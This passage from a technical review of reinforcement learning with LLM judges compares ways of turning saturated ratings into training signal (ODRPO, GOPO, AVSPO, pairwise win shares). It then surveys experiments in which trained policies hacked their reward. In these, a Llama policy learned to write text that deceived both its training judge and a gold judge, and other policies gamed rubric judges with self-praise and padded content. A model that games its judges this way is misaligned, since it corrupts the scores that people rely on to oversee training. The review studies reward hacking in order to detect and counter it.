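| ODRPO, no weights | −2.65 | −23.8 | 9 |
| ODRPO, Gini | −4.50 | −30.5 | 6.8 |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median | −4.50 | −14.1 | 3.1 |

The ratios matter more than the absolute values, because the team rescales the advantages across the batch afterwards.

Patel and colleagues argue that thresholds limit the damage from a noisy rating, since an answer that deserves a 10 and gets a 9 affects only the top test. This holds for the other answers in the group. In the earlier example of four 10s, three 9s and one 2, GRPO slightly encourages the 9s, while Gini weighting gives the 10s +6.9 and the 9s about zero. But the answer with the mistaken rating may fare worse. If the judge wrongly applies its veto rule, the penalty for the undeserved 1, relative to that for an undeserved 9, is far larger under ODRPO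 than under GRPO.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on single ratings from Qwen3-30B, with GRPO and with MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean rating instead of its standard deviation. They tested the models on three benchmarks. FACTS tests whether answers stay faithful to a document, AlpacaEval gives the win rate against the untrained policy, and IFEval uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions. Each cell shows scores out of 100 for the base method, Gini weighting, and Gini-Median, in that order.

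| Policy and base method | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0 → 20.1 → 20.0 | 56.9 → 57.1 → 58.1 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 14.2 → 16.0 → 16.3 | 53.2 → 56.9 → 57.2 | 66.1 → 64.5 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 12.2 → 13.0 → 13.0 | 55.3 → 56.6 → 56.4 | 65.2 → 64.7 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 11.7 → 12.7 → 13.3 | 55.3 → 56.3 → 56.0 | 64.3 → 65.4 → 66.4 |

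ODRPO won all 16 comparisons on FACTS and AlpacaEval, where Gemini models act as judges. On IFEval, which needs no judge, it won four of eight, lost three and tied one. Its gains over GRPO were about one point on FACTS and 0.2 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval, where 805 questions leave a sampling error of nearly two points in each win rate. The larger gains, including the 14.8% relative gain that the paper highlights, are over MaxRL. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO, its training reward crashed about 60% of the way through the data, which did not happen in the ODRPO runs. ODRPO may make training more stable, or the crash may have been an accident of one run.

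ODRPO's weights seem to matter little. On Qwen2.5-7B, ODRPO averaged 47.8 over the three benchmarks with no weights, 47.5 with Gini weights and 48.1 with Gini-Median weights, while GRPO averaged 46.9. The unweighted version is nearly the same as subtracting the mean, so the obvious control is a run that only subtracts the mean, but the experiments don't include one. MaxRL is the closest substitute because it doesn't inflate near-ties either, and it averaged below GRPO on both models. But it is an imperfect substitute because it also gives more weight to prompts with low average ratings.

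In a further test, the team gave each rollout up to 32 ratings and used the most common one. ODRPO with a single rating (56.9 or 57.2 on AlpacaEval) beat MaxRL with any number of ratings, whose best was 54.6 with 16. Plain GRPO also scored 56.9 with a single rating, so the gap reflects MaxRL's weakness here as much as the effect of thresholds. More ratings still helped the Gini-Median version, which reached 59.8 with 32.

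Patel and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for thresholds. They show that with three or more possible ratings, GRPO's average update is not the gradient of any single objective, so no fixed quantity exists that training steadily increases. With thresholds and GRPO's normalization, such an objective does exist. For large groups it is

$$J = \frac{2}{\pi} \sum_{m=2}^{10} \arcsin\sqrt{P_m}$$

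averaged over prompts, where P_m is the chance that an answer is rated m or higher. The guarantee doesn't cover the versions they trained, because the rescaling across the batch breaks it, and so does the median in Gini-Median.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the size of the gaps altogether. They sort the rollouts by reward and space the advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

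$$A_i = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G - 1}$$

In a group of eight, neighbouring ranks are 0.57 apart. The method uses ranks because reward models learn from comparisons, which should make their ordering of two answers more trustworthy than the distance between their scores. It amplifies small score differences by design, on the assumption that they are reliable.

The trained reward models in these experiments give continuous scores, so ties are rare, and the formula gives every rollout its own rank. Integer ratings would need a rule for ties. If the software broke them arbitrarily, eight 10s would get advantages from +2 to −2 that are unrelated to quality. Even with seven 10s and a 9, three of the 10s would get negative advantages. If tied answers shared their average rank instead, eight 10s would all get zero. With seven 10s and a 9, each 10 would get +0.29 and the 9 would get −2.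 These advantages are three-quarters the size of GRPO's, and they would be the same if the 9 were a 1.

Using ranks changes the pattern only when a group contains at least three different ratings. In a group of four 10s, three 9s and one 2, shared ranks give each 10 +1.14, each 9 −0.86 and the 2 −2. Ranking therefore clearly discourages the 9s, while GRPO slightly encourages them. Ranking removes the influence of an outlier, but it also gives full weight to one-point gaps that a noisy judge might reverse on a second pass.

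Choi and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with eight rollouts per prompt and had GPT-5 compare their outputs with those of models trained with GRPO for the same number of steps. For the 8B model, the rank-based policy won 52% to 61% of summary comparisons at every checkpoint and sampling temperature. On open-ended chat it won 46% to 59%, and five of the 24 win rates were below 50%. The rank-based policy reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps.

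Some of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight rollouts, the squared rank advantages add up to 1.71 times the GRPO total, and Choi and colleagues connect the larger gradients to a steeper rise in divergence from the reference model. A comparison at equal steps therefore doesn't separate the effect of using ranks from the effect of larger updates. The experiments are also weak evidence about how the method would work with integer judges, because it relies on a full ordering of the group, which coarse ratings don't provide.

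### Discarding tied groups

An algorithm can also discard a tied group and generate another. *DAPO* (2025) uses this approach, called dynamic sampling, to fill each batch with groups whose rewards vary. If a share t of groups tie, the policy must generate an average of 1/(1 − t) groups for each one kept, and the judge must rate them all. The table assumes groups of eight, equally difficult prompts, and ratings of either 10 or 9.

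| Chance of a 10 | Tied groups | Groups generated per group kept | Kept groups with exactly one 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17% | 1.2 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 1.8 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 3.0 | 83% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 12.9 | 97% |

The last column shows a second drawback of resampling, which is specific to ratings. As scores saturate, resampling fills the batch with groups in which a single answer fell one point short, and GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65. With the judge from the earlier example, which mistakenly gives a 9 to five percent of answers that deserve a 10, resampling discards every correctly rated group and trains only on groups that contain a rating error.

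He and colleagues compared three ways of handling tied groups on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with right-or-wrong rewards. After training, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 65.0% with plain GRPO, 67.1% when they dropped tied groups without replacing them, and 68.3% with dynamic sampling, which replaces them and used 80% more compute to generate answers. Their recipe has no drift penalty, so tied groups already contributed nothing, and dropping them presumably helped by giving the remaining groups more weight in the average. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, neither change made a clear difference.

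Li and colleagues found a smaller benefit from resampling, which also took more computation. They generated lists for three times as many requests as they needed and preferred groups whose rewards varied. The share of list positions at which all eight rollouts had the same reward fell from 56% to 0.7%, but recall rose by only 0.2 points, within the margin of error, and each step took nearly three times as long. They also tried rewarding each list against the titles from all of a request's responders, instead of one responder drawn at random, which adds information to the reward in a way resampling can't. This raised recall by 1.6 points with little extra computation.

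In both experiments, the reward depended on an exact match, so different rewards within a group reflected a real difference between answers. An LLM judge's scores can differ even when the answers are equally good, and neither experiment tested resampling when most of the variation is one-point judge noise.

### Giving tied groups a signal

He and colleagues' own method, AVSPO, keeps tied groups and adds made-up rewards to the calculation. These virtual rewards belong to no answer. They only change the mean and standard deviation that the algorithm uses to compute the advantages of the real ones. When all eight answers are correct and the method adds one virtual reward, its value is 0.5. The mean falls to 0.944, the standard deviation is 0.157, and every real answer gets

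$$A = \frac{1 - 0.944}{0.157} = +0.35$$

When all eight answers are wrong, the virtual rewards are small positive numbers, and every answer gets the same negative advantage. The number of virtual rewards grows with the share of tied groups in the batch, and the method takes effect only when that share passes a threshold that adapts during training.

The method gives every answer in a tied group the same push, so it doesn't rank them. For right-or-wrong rewards, He et al. prove that this push still raises the policy's chance of success on average. PPO's learned baseline has a similar effect when it predicts a lower score than the group receives.

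In the comparison with dynamic sampling, AVSPO scored 74.1% on MATH without extra generation. Across six models, it raised average accuracy by about four to six points over GRPO. On GSM8K, the model scored 86.3% before training, 69.7% after training with AVSPO and 65.3% after training with GRPO, so AVSPO only made the drop smaller.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B tested the two kinds of tie separately. GRPO without virtual rewards scored 58.6% on MATH. Adding virtual rewards only to groups with every answer wrong raised the score to 63.2%, adding them only to groups with every answer right raised it to 60.8%, and adding them to both raised it to 67.2%. Saturated ratings correspond to the all-right case, which produced the smaller gain on its own.

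The formula does not transfer directly to ratings. It treats any group with a positive reward as a success and places the virtual rewards below the observed score. On a scale from 1 to 10, eight answers rated 2 would get the same +0.35 as eight answers rated 10. A fixed reference point would avoid this. With a reference of 7, for example, training would encourage a group of 10s and discourage a group of 2s. But if the answers rated 10 differ in quality, training would still encourage them all equally. He et al. recommend their diagnostic specifically for right-or-wrong rewards from exact checkers.

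*No Prompt Left Behind* (2025) also uses tied groups in reasoning tasks, and adjusts the advantages according to entropy, a measure of the policy's uncertainty. Entropy can give some tokens more weight than others, but because it comes from the policy, it doesn't measure which answer is better.

*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both near-ties and tied groups. It trains a policy to satisfy several constraints at once, such as a length limit and a required format, using a reward with only a few possible values. The method samples rollouts at several temperatures, or levels of randomness, so that the answers and their rewards vary more. Two anchors, reference points outside the group's own mean, restore a signal when all the rewards are equal. A bounded function then limits the size of the updates, which differs in purpose from bounding rewards to limit exploitation.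 Together with a change to the drift penalty, these steps raised strict constraint satisfaction by up to 5% over GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B.

The constraints in that work are verifiable, so answers with equal rewards satisfy them equally well. Of the four changes, only varying the temperature could lead a judge to give different ratings to answers it would otherwise rate the same, and only if the added randomness makes the answers differ enough in quality to move the rating by a full point.

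## Experiments with comparing answers instead of rating them

Two answers that both got a 10 stay tied under every rescaling, but a judge that reads them side by side may still prefer one. Comparison methods collect such preferences within a group and turn them into rewards. The usual reward is each answer's share of wins against the others:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of answers in the group that } i \text{ beats}}{G - 1}$$

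Suppose answers A, B, C and D all got a 10. The judge then compares all six pairs. It prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GRPO advantage from ratings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of wins | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage from wins | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

A judge can also rank the whole group in one call. If the rewards are then spaced evenly from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst, each answer's reward equals the share of the other answers it beats.

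This reward cannot saturate, because every comparison produces exactly one win. The shares of wins always average one half, however good the answers are, and if all four answers improve without changing rank, their rewards stay the same. If the judge must always choose a winner, eight answers can't all receive the same reward, because their 28 wins don't divide evenly among them.

Smaller ties can return if the judge's preferences are inconsistent. When it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each of the three has one win against the other two. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, repair such cycles by repeating each comparison and looking for a ranking that conflicts with as few of the judge's votes as possible.

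### Accuracy of ratings and comparisons

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested whether LLM judges compare more accurately than they rate. The judges, two Gemini models, read 2,046 text descriptions of a simulated spacecraft's attempts to land. They rated each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs, and ranked whole groups with ties allowed. The simulator's reward was the true score, and the accuracies below count a tie as half correct.

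| Judge | Rating | Ranking | Direct comparison | Pairs tied by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs tied in its ratings, compared with only 2.7% in its rankings. It ranked more accurately than Flash-Lite but rated less accurately, so a stronger judge doesn't necessarily give more informative ratings. Ties explain only part of the gap in accuracy between Flash's ratings and its rankings. Its ratings were correct on about 61% of the pairs they separated, which is still below the accuracy of its rankings.

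All these accuracies are modest, partly because the simulator withholds its landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly, a rule missing from the judges' instructions. The advantage of comparison was 10 to 15 points when the attempts were clearly different, but every format was close to chance when the true scores were nearly equal.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of pairs tied, compared with 16% under the reference labels. GPT-5 then compared answers directly in a matched test on 7,000 pairs, where it could also declare a tie.

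| | Rating each answer | Comparing the two |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with ties as half correct | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery measures how much better the judge's choices are than random ones, where 100% means always choosing the better answer. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same rating although the reference labels favoured one. When it compared the answers directly, it chose a winner in 98% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that did not show in its ratings. The test included 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and these pairs raised the recovery figures.

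The result reversed when the judge had to find the best of four answers, and comparing all six pairs did worse than rating each answer. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% with ratings and 12.3% with comparisons. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% with ratings and 68.6% with comparisons. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's ratings had recovered only 21% in the main benchmark, so the pilot may not be representative. Still, it shows that an advantage on single pairs doesn't always carry over to groups of answers, which are what GRPO uses.

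A comparing judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first, a weakness that pointwise judges lack. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both types of judge on the same preference pairs. Their 8-billion-parameter comparing judge was rewarded for consistency, but in a test of correctness it still changed its verdict on 28.7% of pairs when the answers were swapped. The pointwise judge, which could give fractional scores, scored both answers the same on only 9.4% of pairs. It was right on 53.8% of pairs, while the comparing judge was right in both orders on 43.9%.

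That measure treats a changed verdict as a complete failure. Training could instead run the judge on both orders and count a contradiction as a tie. When ties and contradictions both count as half correct, the pointwise judge scores 58.5% and the comparing judge nearly the same, 58.3%. At 70 billion parameters, they score 71.9% and 72.6%. Comparison therefore helps most over a judge whose ratings cluster heavily, and much less over a pointwise judge that has been trained to spread its scores.

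### Training on wins and rankings

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct training comparison. Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with eight rollouts per prompt and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The runs differed only in how the judge's feedback was turned into a reward. Before training, the model scored 32.1 on Deep Research Bench.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two |
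|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Rubric scores | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Rubric scores, each criterion normalized separately (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Share of wins over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Repeated tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Repeated tournaments, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The run with a single overall score lost its entire gain in the second pass, while the run with win shares kept improving. But GDPO, which uses only scores, matched the comparison of all pairs, so making better use of the existing ratings worked equally well here. The tournament results varied by up to 11 points between settings, with no clear pattern in the number of repeats, so the best setting's lead may be partly due to chance. The judge used in training also scored the benchmark, so exploitation of the judge remains possible.

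The *RRC* experiments show that how comparisons are converted into rewards matters, although they don't test integer ratings. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a judge of the same size that reasons before choosing between two answers. Their baseline compared each rollout with one reference answer and used the probability of the judge's verdict as the reward. Once the judge has written its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, much as an explanation narrows the expected score.

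Counting each rollout's wins against the rest of its group raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 38.7%. Counting wins against a set of fixed answers, called anchors, raised it to 39.4%, or 41.3% with eight votes per comparison. A conventional reward model trained on the same preferences led to 33.2%. The improvement was not limited to win rates decided by judges. On MATH-500, where the correct answers are known, accuracy rose from 41.2% with the baseline to 46.4% with wins in the group and 47.8% with anchors.

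In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking model that reads four answers at once and outputs their order. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on its rankings scored 81.3 on WritingBench, compared with 72.9 and 73.1 for policies trained on the scores of two public reward models. Converting those models' scores to ranks added only 0.8 and 1.6 points, so most of the gain came from the ranking model. That model also had its own training data, which may explain part of its lead.

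The same team used rankings to break ties in mathematics, where the share of groups with both right and wrong answers fell below 40% late in training. They added a small rank bonus to the right-or-wrong reward. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 53.4% with GRPO to 55.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and from 62.9% to 65.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The bonus also favoured shorter correct answers, so it reflected more than the ranking model's preferences.

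Training on comparisons did not prevent policies from exploiting the judge. Liu and colleagues, whose pointwise judges had proved exploitable, also trained Llama-3.1-8B on win shares from two judges based on Qwen3-8B, one with reasoning and one without. On ordinary answers, the non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs, and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge still learned to do well by that judge's standard while doing badly by the gold judge's. The policy trained with the reasoning judge won about 91% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, close to OpenAI's o3, but it did so by writing text that misled the judges.

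### The cost of comparing

The number of ratings grows in proportion to the group, while the number of pairs grows with its square.

| Method | Judge calls, group of 8 | Judge calls, group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each answer | 8 | 16 |
| Compare all pairs | 28 | 120 |
| Compare all pairs in both orders | 56 | 240 |
| Compare each answer with four anchors | 32 | 64 |
| One knockout tournament | 7 | 15 |
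| Rank the whole group at once | 1 | 1 |

The judge also has to read two answers for each comparison. Comparing every pair in a group of eight once means reading 56 answers instead of 8, roughly in line with the sixfold training time that Liu and colleagues reported. For this reason, they ran no larger experiments with judges that compare answers.

A knockout tournament needs few comparisons but ranks answers coarsely. Half of the answers lose in the first round and tie at the bottom, and two strong answers may meet early. Yang and colleagues repeat the tournament with new pairings, but four knockouts of eight answers take 28 comparisons, as many as comparing every pair. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, first compare every answer with one the policy generated without randomness, and use the results to keep strong answers apart in the early rounds. This takes about 14 comparisons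 for eight answers, or 28 if each pair is compared in both orders, and they report nearly the same accuracy as comparing all pairs.

Ranking the whole group in one call takes the least compute, but the judge must then process every answer at once. The ranking model of Niu and colleagues takes four answers at a time, so it ranks a group of eight as two separate sets of four and never compares answers from different sets.

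### What a win share leaves out

Unlike a rating, a win share measures only whether an answer is better than the others it is compared with, so the best of eight useless answers gets the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the reward curve can't show whether training has converged, and Liu and colleagues had to track progress by comparing their policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues prove a related limit for their reweighting of rubrics. Adding a constant to every score on a criterion leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so the differences alone can't show how saturated the criterion is.

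Anchors restore some of this information, because a policy beats more of them as it improves. But once every answer in a group beats every anchor, the answers all tie again, as they do at the top of a rating scale.

Relative rewards can also discourage good answers, since about half of each group falls below the mean. Niu and colleagues found this unacceptable for correct solutions in mathematics, so they limited the negative advantages of those solutions to almost zero. They could do this because a program identified which solutions were correct. Open-ended tasks would need an absolute rating to identify good answers.

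Comparing answers also discards the size of the difference between them. Yu gives the example of one action that always earns 0 and another that earns 1 in 90% of cases and −20 in the rest. Training on wins favours the second action because it usually wins, although its average reward is −1.1. In Yu's tests, GRPO with ordinary rewards also favoured the second action, because it divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting only the mean avoided this mistake.

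The most serious objection to comparison near saturation is that it can separate answers that are equally good and should tie. If the judge must pick winners among eight such answers and picks at random, their win shares will differ, and normalization will turn those differences into full-sized advantages. Zhang and colleagues favour comparison because ratings of similar answers are noisy. In one group they examined, repeated ratings of the same answer varied about as much as ratings of different answers. However, forced choices between similar answers can also be noisy.

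Yu shows that random errors cancel out on average when they are symmetric. If the judge gets a pair wrong with probability q, the expected result of the comparison is multiplied by 1 − 2q, which is zero when the judge guesses at random. In a simulated landing task with about 25% of labels wrong, the final score fell only from 262 to 258 when the errors were concentrated among near-ties, but to 70 when they were spread over all pairs.

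A consistent bias adds up, as it does with ratings. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the longest of eight equally good answers gets an average advantage of about +0.5. If a pointwise judge gave all eight a 10, none would get an advantage. Allowing ties helps only if the judge declares them.

Near-ties can also leave a policy with little to learn from even when the judge is unbiased. In a small experiment, Yu used an LLM judge's rankings to train a policy to land and to finish on the left half of the pad. The judge had recognized left-hand landings in 98% of test pairs, but early in training almost every attempt crashed, and the judge ordered similar crashes correctly only 53% of the time. In all five runs the policy learned to finish on the left, but it landed in only 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when the comparisons contained no errors.

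## Experiments that check saturated scores against a second judge

Liu and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether policies earn top ratings by exploiting the judge, because at intervals throughout each run, both the training judge and a gold judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 test prompts. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b. The training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate the gold judge on about 164,000 examples. They judged three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which were trained with GRPO in groups of eight for up to 1,200 steps.

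### Top scores and falling quality

With judges that scored without reasoning, most policies reached the maximum score of 9 while their gold scores fell, although gold scores peaked later and higher with larger judges. The policies saturated even though the reward was the expected score, which is continuous, because they had found answers for which the judge put all its probability on 9. Training can continue after the curve of expected scores looks flat, since GRPO's normalization turns even the differences among scores from 8.98 to 9.00 into full-strength updates.

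Two common precautions did not prevent reward hacking. When the Llama policy was trained with the 14B judge and penalized for drifting from the original model, reward hacking was similar at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but policies trained with the 14B judge still exploited it.

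A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted the results of training. A 4B judge that reasoned before scoring agreed with the gold judge slightly less (85.9) than the 14B judge without reasoning, yet the gold score of the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge kept rising.

### A gold judge that shares the weakness

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold scores rose along with the training scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The rise was misleading because the Llama policy had learned to deceive both the training judge and the gold judge. It used the same strategy in all 100 outputs that the team read.

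Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the deception did not fix the problem. The same policy also deceived a third judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. The policy scored 89.6% there, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

A second judge exposes only the errors that it doesn't share with the first. The reasoning judges in this experiment had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When the team trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the policies' gold scores showed the familiar pattern of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a training judge more effective. The result could also mean that the training judges learned the gold judge's blind spots and rewarded the policy for exploiting them. Liu and colleagues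 warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark.

### Checking against known answers

An answer key avoids this problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. This reward was a continuous score based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the solution was right. Wang used the answer key only to measure the results.

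The table compares the start of training with later stages. The threshold for accepting an answer is the score that 80% of correct answers exceeded before training.

| Judge | Policy | All test answers accepted | Wrong training answers accepted | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
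| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

These figures separate the three causes of high scores. The share of wrong answers that a judge accepts before training measures its leniency, the growth of that share during training measures exploitation, and test accuracy measures improvement. The 1.5B judge was lenient from the start, and the policies exploited it almost completely.

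The 7B judge's acceptance rate levelled off well below 100%, but the share of wrong answers it accepted still more than doubled. A model can therefore exploit a judge even when the scores stay well below the maximum, although accuracy did not fall in these runs.

None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised average test accuracy by more than four points at any stage, which is roughly the sampling error on 200 problems. Rewarding correct answers directly, with the same training recipe, raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge was the obstacle for this policy. The 0.5B policy made no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so the judge can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

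### When the gap opens

Wang also measured how early exploitation begins. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers accepted before training and F is the current share, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

h is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. In 33 of 42 runs, h passed 0.3 before the policy's accuracy on its training problems peaked, so exploitation began while accuracy was still rising. Much of that rise came from the policy sampling less randomly, not from new ability.

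Studies of rubrics reach a similar conclusion on open-ended tasks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics every 25 steps. The exploitation rate looks only at criteria that the training judge has just begun to credit:

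$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

The rate is the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that the whole panel rejects. If the panel rejects four of ten equally weighted criteria, the rate is 40%. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

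The answers got worse with the weak judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The rising rate alone would not show this decline, because the rate could also rise as real gains run out and the judge's mistakes make up more of the new credits.

In both runs with the weak judge, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training, while the training score was highest at or near the final checkpoint. The two scores had therefore diverged before the training score levelled off, so a developer who waited for a plateau would have stopped training too late.

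The panel is an imperfect check on GPT-OSS-120B. On about 3,200 judgments by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so its disagreements with the panel are not all errors. The panel's instructions mattered even more. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, and a second judge that uses the same rubric can't detect problems the rubric doesn't cover.

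*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied runs in which training scores came close to the ceiling. GPT-4o-mini judged the training answers, and every 20 steps both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of questions. For Qwen3-8B on medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

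The team also hid a random part of each rubric at every step, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on any one criterion. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Rubric during training | Training score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Complete | 98.0 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About half hidden | 97.6 | 30.1 |
| Science | Complete | 94.8 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half hidden | 95.7 | 57.4 |

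On science questions, two runs differed by less than a point in training score but by seven points in gold score, so the training scores gave almost no indication of which policy was better.

Yang and colleagues rely on the direction of the gold curve rather than the size of the gap between the two judges' scores. A gold judge that always scores answers ten points too low shifts the whole curve down, but this constant error can't make the curve fall while the training judge's score rises. The argument assumes that the gold judge's bias stays constant. In Liu's experiment the bias evidently changed, because the policy moved towards answers that the gold judge overrated.

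Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) removed some of this uncertainty in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting the judge's bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward for an answer is a clean judge's score plus 0.5 if a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a favoured word, so the average gap between the full reward and the clean score is half the share of answers with the feature. They date the start of exploitation to the first step at which both this gap and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers pass set thresholds.

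Exploitation appeared in six of eight settings, beginning between step 68 and step 478. After it began, the full reward kept rising while the clean score fell or stalled. Exploitation began latest for features that rarely accompanied good answers early in training. On HealthBench, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the original model.

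The score keeps climbing partly because the design adds the bonus on top of the clean score. An ordinary judge's bias can't push scores past the top of its fixed scale, so they may stop rising sooner. Still, in all these studies, any loss of quality began before the scores reached a stable maximum.

### What pass/fail verdicts conceal

The gold judges in these studies provide information that doesn't come from the training judge. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) asks how much an observer could learn from the training judge's verdicts alone. Cole assumes that the judge has a hidden score for each criterion and reports only whether it exceeds a cutoff. If the cutoff is 7 and training doubles every answer's distance from it, the verdicts stay the same, so an observer who sees only the verdicts can't detect the change.

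| Hidden score | After the stretch | Pass/fail | Three grades, with a second cutoff at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | Pass → pass | Full → full |
| 6 | 5 | Fail → fail | Partial → partial |
| 5 | 3 | Fail → fail | Partial → none |
| 3.5 | 0 | Fail → fail | None → none |

Three of the four answers have become worse by the judge's hidden standard, but no pass/fail verdict has changed. A three-grade scale shows the change because one answer has crossed the second cutoff.

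Cole proves a general version for normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The pass rate depends only on (7 − μ)/σ, the cutoff's distance from the mean in standard deviations. A mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 4 both give a value of 1 and a pass rate of 16%. Adding a second cutoff at 4 gives the value of (4 − μ)/σ as well. Subtracting one value from the other gives σ, which can then be used to find μ. With both cutoffs, 53% of answers get the middle grade in the first case and 24% in the second.

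If the scores are normally distributed and the cutoffs stay fixed, adding a third grade to the scale is enough to detect every stretch of this kind. On any scale with a finite number of grades, changes that keep a score within one grade can still go undetected.

One kind of change stays hidden even if the judge reports its exact scores. Cole describes the score on criterion j as

$$S_j = \lambda_j\,\theta + \varepsilon_j$$

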